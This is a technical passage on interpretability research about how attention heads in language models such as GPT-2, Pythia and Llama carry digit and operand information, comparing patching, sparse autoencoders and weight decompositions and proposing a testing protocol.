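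For digits, replacing a head's output with its average over a narrow set of similar prompts should work better than replacing it with zeros or a dataset average. To erase only the units digit of the first number in 47 + 38, a researcher can use the head's average output over the ten sums from 40 + 38 to 49 + 38. This keeps the head's information about the tens digit and the second number, and gives all ten digits equal weight. An average over ordinary text would lean towards 0 and 5 if round numbers are more common there.

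### Patching one direction across several heads

Distributed alignment search can treat several heads as one long vector. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* to find where GPT-2 represents whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. They trained a single direction for each part of the model and found this information mainly in layer 8, counting from 0.

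| Part patched in layer 8 | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | about 70% |
| Output of the whole attention sublayer | about 48% |
| Heads 6 and 10 together | under 20% |
| Any single head | 0% |
| MLP activations | 4% |

Wu and colleagues then concatenated the outputs of all twelve heads and left out one head at a time. Accuracy fell most without head 6 or head 10, the two heads that earlier work had linked to name position. When they instead added heads cumulatively, starting with the most important, accuracy kept rising. They conclude that the information is distributed across heads. The result was similar for the name itself in the next layer, where the best-known name-copying head scored 0% alone and up to 11 heads were needed to reach roughly the maximum accuracy.

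Testing heads as a group is useful for digits because it can detect information that no single head carries in a usable form. But a head that scores 0% alone may still carry information, because interchange accuracy counts only patches that change the model's top answer. For example, three heads might each carry a complete but weak copy that moves the model halfway to the other answer. Each would score 0% alone, but patching all three together would easily change the answer.

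Weak copies may well be the better explanation here. Name position has only two values, so heads can't easily split it into parts the way they could split a digit. Different heads could still be reliable for different kinds of sentence. A test on digits should therefore record how far each patch shifts the logits as well as how often it changes the answer.

### When a subspace patch misleads

A learned direction can change the answer in the predicted way even if the model never uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units:

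$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the diagonal direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes $h$ from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, but only because the patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate the dormant $h_2$.

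Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small's name task. Patching a learned direction in the layer-8 MLP reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% on average. Patching only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output reduced the lead by 13.5%, and patching the entire MLP activation slightly increased it. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, reducing the lead by more than 100% in all three tests. The residual stream is safer to patch because everything earlier components contribute at that position passes through it, so there is no separate route around the patch.

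In their reply, Wu and colleagues argue that these directions reflect how a network represents information and are not illusions. They also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. Their most technical objection is that the check can reject a genuine direction. In the tiny network, they split $h_3$ into a part that can affect the output and a part that cannot. Patching along the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

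But Wu and colleagues get that number without rescaling the remaining part, which is shorter than the original direction. If it is rescaled to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment, so this check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the tiny network. The evidence from GPT-2's MLP is more convincing.

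*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) suggests the simpler test of comparing the learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. If the learned patch has the larger effect, it is doing something that the whole natural activation does not. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction is slightly suspect, since it reduced the lead by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Checking only the size of the edit isn't enough, because an edit no larger than natural differences can still activate a dormant route.

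This problem could be worse with larger groups of heads. The 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B have 8,192 dimensions in total, but they write to a residual stream with only 4,096. Many combinations of changes in the two layers therefore cancel out by the end of layer 16. A search over all 64 heads could combine changes that cancel out with a dormant direction, much as the diagonal does in the tiny network.

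### Removing a shared subspace from five heads

A researcher can also remove one subspace from the outputs of all the heads in a group, instead of replacing information in them. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) did this with five heads in GPT-2 Small. They found these heads by predicting each head's output from its average behaviour for the tokens involved, then looking for the heads whose outputs differed most from the prediction.

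The five heads write a token's position in the text, which is unrelated to the digit's identity. Three of them attend almost entirely to the start of the text, and the exact amount of attention varies with position. Two heads write position in largely the same directions, while another pair shares almost no directions. Because of this partial overlap, Adler and colleagues built one 20-dimensional subspace that captures most of the position signal from all five heads. They removed it from the heads' outputs and measured how much the model's loss on ordinary text increased.

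| Intervention | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| Remove the same subspace from other layer-1 heads | 0.0003 |
| Remove a random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

The effect is small but clearly larger than in either control. The original position signal from the embeddings was still there, so later components must use the version the heads write. Because the five heads were tested together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes or whether some are backups.

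The loss increased most, by 0.028 nats, when the model was predicting a token inside a number. But the heads carry information about position, and Adler and colleagues think they help the model continue sequences, including sequences of numbers. A larger loss increase on numeric tokens is therefore poor evidence that a group of heads encodes digits. The cluster may be specific to models like GPT-2. Adler and colleagues did not find one in Gemma 2 2B, whose position encoding doesn't put absolute position into what heads copy.

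### Fair comparisons

A group of heads nearly always looks better on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones, because some heads rank highly partly by chance. Learned directions have the same problem. Makelov and colleagues tested theirs on new names, objects and sentence templates, and found that overfitting was a concern when the training data contained only a few names. There are only ten digits, so researchers should test on numbers and templates that were not used to choose the heads or train the direction.

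Random groups of heads are also necessary as controls, because removing several heads often does some damage regardless of their function. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the random controls for one model had effects of 20.3% and 23.9%, and the main ablation raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests very general damage. The study's design is still useful for testing whether a function depends on one head or many. It separately removed five heads with a known function, the rest of their group, and the whole group, and compared each with matched random sets.

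Matching only the number of heads is a weak control. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the name-copying heads in depth, damage and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets on new prompts gave a ranking that identified the known backups slightly worse than chance, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads and not just to a damaged model.

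### A protocol for digit identity

Combining these methods could test whether one head in Llama 3 8B moves the units digit of the first number to the end of the prompt. Layers 15 and 16 are the natural place to start.

1. Make groups of ten sums that differ only in this digit, such as 40 + 38 to 49 + 38. Use half of the groups to choose heads and keep the other half for testing.
2. Erase the digit from all 64 heads by replacing each output at the last position with its average over the ten sums. If the model then guesses evenly among the ten possible answers, the damage will be about 2.30 nats. Much less damage would mean that the digit also arrives by another route, and the search should include more layers.
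3. Measure the effect of erasing the digit from each head alone, then again after erasing it from the strongest head. Choose up to eight heads that do well on either measure, so that the list can include backups.
4. On the test sums, erase the digit from each of the 255 subsets of these eight heads. Then do the reverse: erase it from all 64 heads and restore the original outputs of each subset. Compare the results with random sets from the same layers that have outputs of similar size.
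5. Swap the outputs of single heads and groups between sums for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. Record both the model's answer and the change in logits. If a learned subspace has a larger effect than swapping the group's complete outputs, don't count the difference as evidence.
6. Repeat the tests for the tens digit and the second number, and measure the damage on tasks without numbers.

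The researcher should fix the thresholds before looking at the test sums. Restoring one head might count as enough if it recovers 90% of the lost log-probability for every digit. The table shows how the main possibilities would differ.

| Possibility | Restore one head | Swap one head's output |
|---|---|---|
| One digit head | Recovers all ten digits, for one head only | Changes the answer for nearly all 90 pairs |
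| Several full copies | Recovers all ten digits, for more than one head | Shifts the logits for all pairs, but may not change the answer |
| Weak copies | Recovers every digit partly | Shifts the logits in the right direction for all pairs |
| Different parts | Leaves particular digits confused | Works for some pairs and consistently fails for others |

A head that passes the test for the units digit might also pass it for the tens digit. It would then carry the whole number, as the results of Mamidanna and colleagues suggest, and "operand head" would be a better name for it.

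Llama's tokeniser makes that outcome more likely, because 47 is a single token and one head can fetch both digits. Researchers should therefore also run the same protocol on Gemma 2 9B, where separate heads could fetch the 4 and the 7. Gemma writes the 8 of 85 first, so they would have to test the units digit at the next step, when the model is about to write the 5.

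## Decompositions that do not take the head as the unit

That protocol removes, restores and swaps whole heads, so its results are always in terms of heads. But heads are units of the architecture, and the computation a model learns may not divide into the same units. Under attention superposition, heads share behaviours and each head takes part in several, so a behaviour can't be cleanly assigned to one head.

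Training gives a model little reason to keep a behaviour in one head. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) works this out for a toy model with three heads, in which head $h$ contributes some amount $c_{hj}$ of feature $j$. The loss depends only on the totals

$$w_j = \sum_{h=1}^{3} c_{hj}$$

If the best total for some feature is 1, the loss is the same whether one head supplies all of it or three heads each supply a third. Training may still favour one of these splits.

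### Five behaviours in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model of attention superposition. The researchers invented five attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output, after a ReLU. The model learned a single 2×5 mixing matrix, which it used both to blend the five attention patterns into two and to blend the five OV circuits into two.

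Let $m_i$ be the column for behaviour $i$, which gives its share in each of the two heads. Before the ReLU, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X W_j$$

where $X$ holds the token vectors, $A_i$ is the attention pattern of behaviour $i$ and $W_j$ is the OV circuit of behaviour $j$. The terms with $i = j$ are the five behaviours the model should reproduce. The others are interference, in which one behaviour's attention pattern moves another behaviour's information.

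Two heads can't make all the interference terms zero, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Anthropic plotted the five columns as points and found a geometry "strongly reminiscent" of its earlier work on superposition, in which a small network stores more features than it has dimensions. In the standard example from that work, five features share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. With that arrangement, $m_i \cdot m_j$ would be 1 for a behaviour with itself, 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest, and the ReLU could discard some of the negative interference.

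Superposition appeared only when the OV circuits were sparse. That makes sense, because an interference term does harm only when the attention pattern and the OV circuit are both non-zero in the same place, which rarely happens if both are sparse. The toy model is very different from a real one, though, because it is given its attention patterns, while a real head computes its own with a softmax. Anthropic also presented the result as a preliminary experiment.

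Small trained models give some support. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that a four-head model trained on two tasks used a separate pair of heads for each task, but in a three-head model, one head worked on both. The two-head addition model that Quirke and Barez trained shared its heads in a similar way. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that heads in its small model never attend fully to the correct token, and that sharpening one head's attention often makes the whole model worse. The heads therefore seem to rely on each other's imprecise attention, although the evidence is tentative.

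In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea on an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which moves information using its own blend of the original heads' attention patterns. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of those features attended between apparently unrelated tokens. A more flexible model nearly always fits somewhat better, but this difference seems too large for flexibility alone to explain.

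Spreading may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. This matters for digits because the operand heads in Llama 3 8B are in layers 15 and 16.

Some of the spread across heads is avoidable. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens, then measured how many heads it takes to account for 90% of the connection between two features. The retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads. So a model can do much the same work with fewer heads per connection, but this doesn't show that the original model's extra heads did nothing.

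### Autoencoders on the joined heads

The first widely used way around the problem was to study a layer's heads together. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took the outputs of all the heads in a layer before the final linear map, joined them into one vector, and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, so the vector has 768 entries.

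Each learned feature $i$ is a direction $d_i$ in this long space, and it splits naturally into one slice per head. Kissane and colleagues credit head $k$ with the share

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If a feature has slices of length 3, 1 and 1 in three heads and nothing in the others, its shares in those three heads are 60%, 20% and 20%. If a feature for the digit 7 belonged to one head, its share in that head would be near 100%.

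The share is only a rough guide to what matters downstream. It is measured before the final linear map, which can magnify one head's slice and shrink another's. It is also the same for every prompt, even if the heads' contributions vary. Kissane and colleagues therefore also split a feature's activation on a particular prompt into a sum of contributions from the heads.

The autoencoders typically described a layer of GPT-2 Small with fewer than 20 active features per token. Splicing their output into the model recovered 76% to 99% of the loss that zeroing the layer would add, depending on the layer. One feature responded to sequences and raised the score of 17 after a 16, much as a successor head would.

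For each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the largest share in that head. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Because these ten features belong most clearly to the head, the estimate is a problem for the requirement that a digit head do little else. But the features describe only what a layer writes, not why a head attends where it does.

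### Thousands of small attention units

Low-Rank Sparse Attention replaces the heads themselves. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a new attention layer to reproduce the output of each original one. The new layer has far more heads, here called units, and each unit is much simpler. A unit at position $i$ computes one number,

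$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

and writes $z_i w_o$ to the residual stream. It therefore reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$, while an ordinary head in Llama 3.1 8B can write through 128 dimensions. Only the units with the largest values of $z_i$ are active at a given token.

In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads, and 128 of them are active at a time. The units are divided into groups of 128 that share query and key weights, so they aren't fully independent. When He and colleagues gave the units smaller query and key matrices, the reconstruction became much worse.

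#### Units for arithmetic

He and colleagues looked for units that matter in two-number sums by removing units and tracing the effect on the answer. They then plotted where each unit is active on a 100 × 100 grid of possible sums. In "36+62=", six units bring the two numbers to the last position.

| Layer | Operand | When the unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | First | The number is between 27 and 43 |
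| 16 | First | The number ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 16 | First | The number ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 15 | Second | The number is between 38 and 63 |
| 15 | Second | The number is between 55 and 99 |
| 15 | Second | The number ends in 2 |

Each set of three units identifies its number, though no single unit does. For the first number, only 6 is in both lists of final digits, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. For the second number, only 62 ends in 2 and lies in both ranges.

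These units are in the same layers as the two main operand heads, L16H21 and L15H13, so they could be parts of what those heads carry. If so, one head would carry a whole operand through several units that each hold part of the information. He and colleagues didn't trace these particular units back to the original heads, so this remains a guess.

The unit for a final 2 is perhaps the closest thing to a digit component that anyone has found in a large model's attention layers. But it moves information about an operand to the equals sign, where the model needs it, rather than creating the digit's identity at the number's own token. It also covers only one digit, and its behaviour depends on the operation. In subtraction, it responds when the smaller number ends in 2. In multiplication, it responds when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division, only when the second number is 2.

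The descriptions are also approximate. For example, He and colleagues described the tokens that activate the unit for 4, 5 and 6 as ending in 4 or 6. The six descriptions single out 36 and 62, but this doesn't prove that the model relies on these units alone. Removing all other units while keeping these six would be a more direct test.

#### How the units map onto heads

He and colleagues expressed each unit's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs and counted how many heads it takes to account for 90% of that output. They did this for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model with 12 heads per layer.

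| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | About half |
| 2 | About a quarter |
| 3 | About an eighth |
| More than 3 | About an eighth |

The main text gives a lower figure of about 25% of units spread over several heads. The two figures agree only if "several" means three or more. On either count, many units belong mostly to a single head, so the head isn't a meaningless unit. One shared unit predicts "you" when the same phrase occurred earlier in the text. It draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5, both known to continue repeated text.

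In Pythia 160M, the replacement left 11.3% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained. Reusing the original query and key weights without further training raised this to 12.4%, so the units seem to learn attention patterns that the original heads don't have individually. The unexplained part could contain digit information, since an earlier example showed that a digit ring can be readable even when it accounts for only 10% of the variance. Most of the units also never became active, which He and colleagues count as an unsolved problem.

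### Components of the weights

Low-Rank Sparse Attention uses new weights to imitate a layer, whereas parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied parameter decomposition to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer.

They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces,

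$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards decompositions in which few pieces are important at a time. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when the unimportant pieces are switched off in any combination, including combinations that an adversary picks to do as much damage as possible. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, with an average of 205 important at each token.

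A piece can span several heads because a layer stores the query matrices of all its heads as one large matrix, and does the same for keys, values and outputs. For head $h$, the score that determines how strongly position $t$ attends to position $t'$ becomes

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\big[(u^h_c)^\top R_{t-t'}\, u^h_{c'}\big]\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_{t'})$$

Here $c$ runs over query pieces and $c'$ over key pieces, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The reading directions $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ are the same for every head. Only the term in square brackets differs between heads, so one pair of pieces can act in all six heads, with a different strength in each.

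#### Attending to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model it is head 1 in layer 1 (L1H1), which gives the previous token about 60% of its attention. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly.

Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece (316) and one key piece (329) that are important on nearly every token. In L1H1 and in other heads, the two together raise the attention score for nearby tokens and have little effect, or even a negative one, at longer distances.

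Removing query piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Removing only the joint contribution of pieces 316 and 329 from the attention scores also destroyed the pattern across heads. So one pair of pieces produces a behaviour that someone searching head by head would have attributed mostly to L1H1.

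The second intervention is more specific, because piece 316 also works with a different key piece to help several heads attend to punctuation. Both interventions measure only attention, so they show what produces the pattern but not how much the model's output depends on it.

The heads seem to share a rule for attending to the previous token but to copy different information from it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read and found about as much overlap as random matrices would have, or slightly less. If digits worked this way, one component would make several heads attend to the number 47, while one of those heads copied the units digit and another copied the number's rough size.

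Bushnaq and colleagues also report that no query or key piece in this layer is confined to a single head. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, as they acknowledge, because the method starts from matrices that already join all the heads, and nothing in its training objective discourages a piece from spanning them. Pieces also vary in how widely they spread. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" has most of its weight in one head, some in a second and almost none in the other four.

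### Whether the parts belong to the model

Any learned decomposition can split one thing into several or merge several into one, and splitting is a particular risk for curved representations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied curves and rings that a language model uses for quantities such as temperatures and days of the week. In practice, many of an autoencoder's features respond only to a short stretch of the curve, and several often cover the same stretch, even though the autoencoder could describe a ring with a few directions that span it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines the same effect, called tiling, for points on a circle.

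The arithmetic units that He and colleagues found may be tiles of this kind. One unit is for numbers that end in 2 and another is for numbers that end in 4, and these could be two stretches of a single digit ring. If so, counting units would make the model's digit code look more fragmented than it is. Each unit writes in only one direction, so no single unit could write a ring, even if the model uses the ring as one object.

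*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that separate features can produce a ring in a plot if they tend to be active together. On this view, the model's real units could be ten digit features, and the ring would only reflect which of them overlap.

The opposite risk is that an encoder that takes all heads as input may merge two heads into one feature just because they are often active together. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a study of a model for images and text, avoids this by training a separate encoder for each head, but this ties every feature to one head from the start. Both designs can therefore influence whether the analysis finds one head or many.

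Bushnaq and colleagues give a good argument that training discourages a decomposition from splitting one general mechanism into many narrow copies. Suppose it splits the mechanism into a hundred copies and marks only one as important at a time. The other 99 must then be harmless whether they are on or off. If they all do the same job, switching them on makes the output far too large, and training penalises the decomposition. In their tests, the number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when they increased the number available eightfold. For the comparison methods, which decompose activations, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

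*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied an earlier version of the method to a toy model that continues repeated sequences. The method reduced five of the model's six query, key and value matrices to a single piece each, so it can find a simple mechanism when there is one.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, however, because some pieces that the method calls unimportant matter in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output diverges from the original when an adversary switches off supposedly unimportant pieces. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 25 after 160 steps. They argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can exploit random noise in inactive parts of the network, but they expected more robustness than this.

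Scaling is another problem. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, note that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses. They ran Bushnaq and colleagues' method on single matrices from larger models, then showed a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

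| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues' method ties each piece of the weights to a feature in the model's activations. Comparing it with Bushnaq and colleagues' method is a little unfair, because they designed theirs to decompose a whole model at once. Still, their previous-token result comes from a small model, and there is no evidence yet that their method works as well on a model the size of Llama 3 8B.

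In GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues recovered pieces that match the known roles of particular heads in the task about people's names. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that, under some conditions, the singular vectors of a single head's weights line up with meaningful features. So working across heads isn't always necessary, and the head may be a good place to start for some behaviours.

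### What a digit component would look like

Suppose again that the ten digits lie on a ring with the perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$, and that a layer's value matrix has one piece that reads $a$ and another that reads $b$. For the digit $d$, head $h$ then receives

$$\cos(36d)^\circ\, u_1^h + \sin(36d)^\circ\, u_2^h$$

along with whatever else the token contains. The reading directions are the same for all heads, but each head passes the two coordinates on in its own way. If the model always uses the two pieces together, it makes sense to call them one component, and Bushnaq and colleagues have a clustering step for this purpose. A single component would then encode the digit, and many heads would carry it. Both answers to the question would be true.

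If this picture is right, removing the first piece from every head would leave only the sine, so the model would confuse 7 with 8, 6 with 9, 2 with 3, 1 with 4 and 0 with 5. Removing one whole head would leave both coordinates intact in the others, so it should weaken the signal without causing these particular mistakes.

A researcher could also remove the component from one head at a time. If removing it from a single head had nearly the same effect as removing it from all of them, the model would have a digit head after all, and the component's small weights in other heads would be unimportant. If the parts in different heads interact, Shapley values could divide the effect among them.

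Llama 3 8B would need extra care because groups of four heads share the same keys and values. Any piece of the value matrix automatically serves all four heads in a group, so spread across those heads would not show anything about how the model learned to handle digits. Spread across different groups would be more informative.

No published study appears to have shown such a component for digit identity. The examples in Bushnaq et al. concern recent tokens, punctuation, grammar and brackets. He et al. found units that carry partial information about operands in Llama 3.1 8B, but they mapped units onto heads only in Pythia 160M. The obvious next step would be to do both analyses in one model.

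Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace computations in Qwen3-1.7B through both Low-Rank Sparse Attention units and MLP features. Qwen models tokenize each digit separately, so different units could retrieve the 4 and the 7 in 47.
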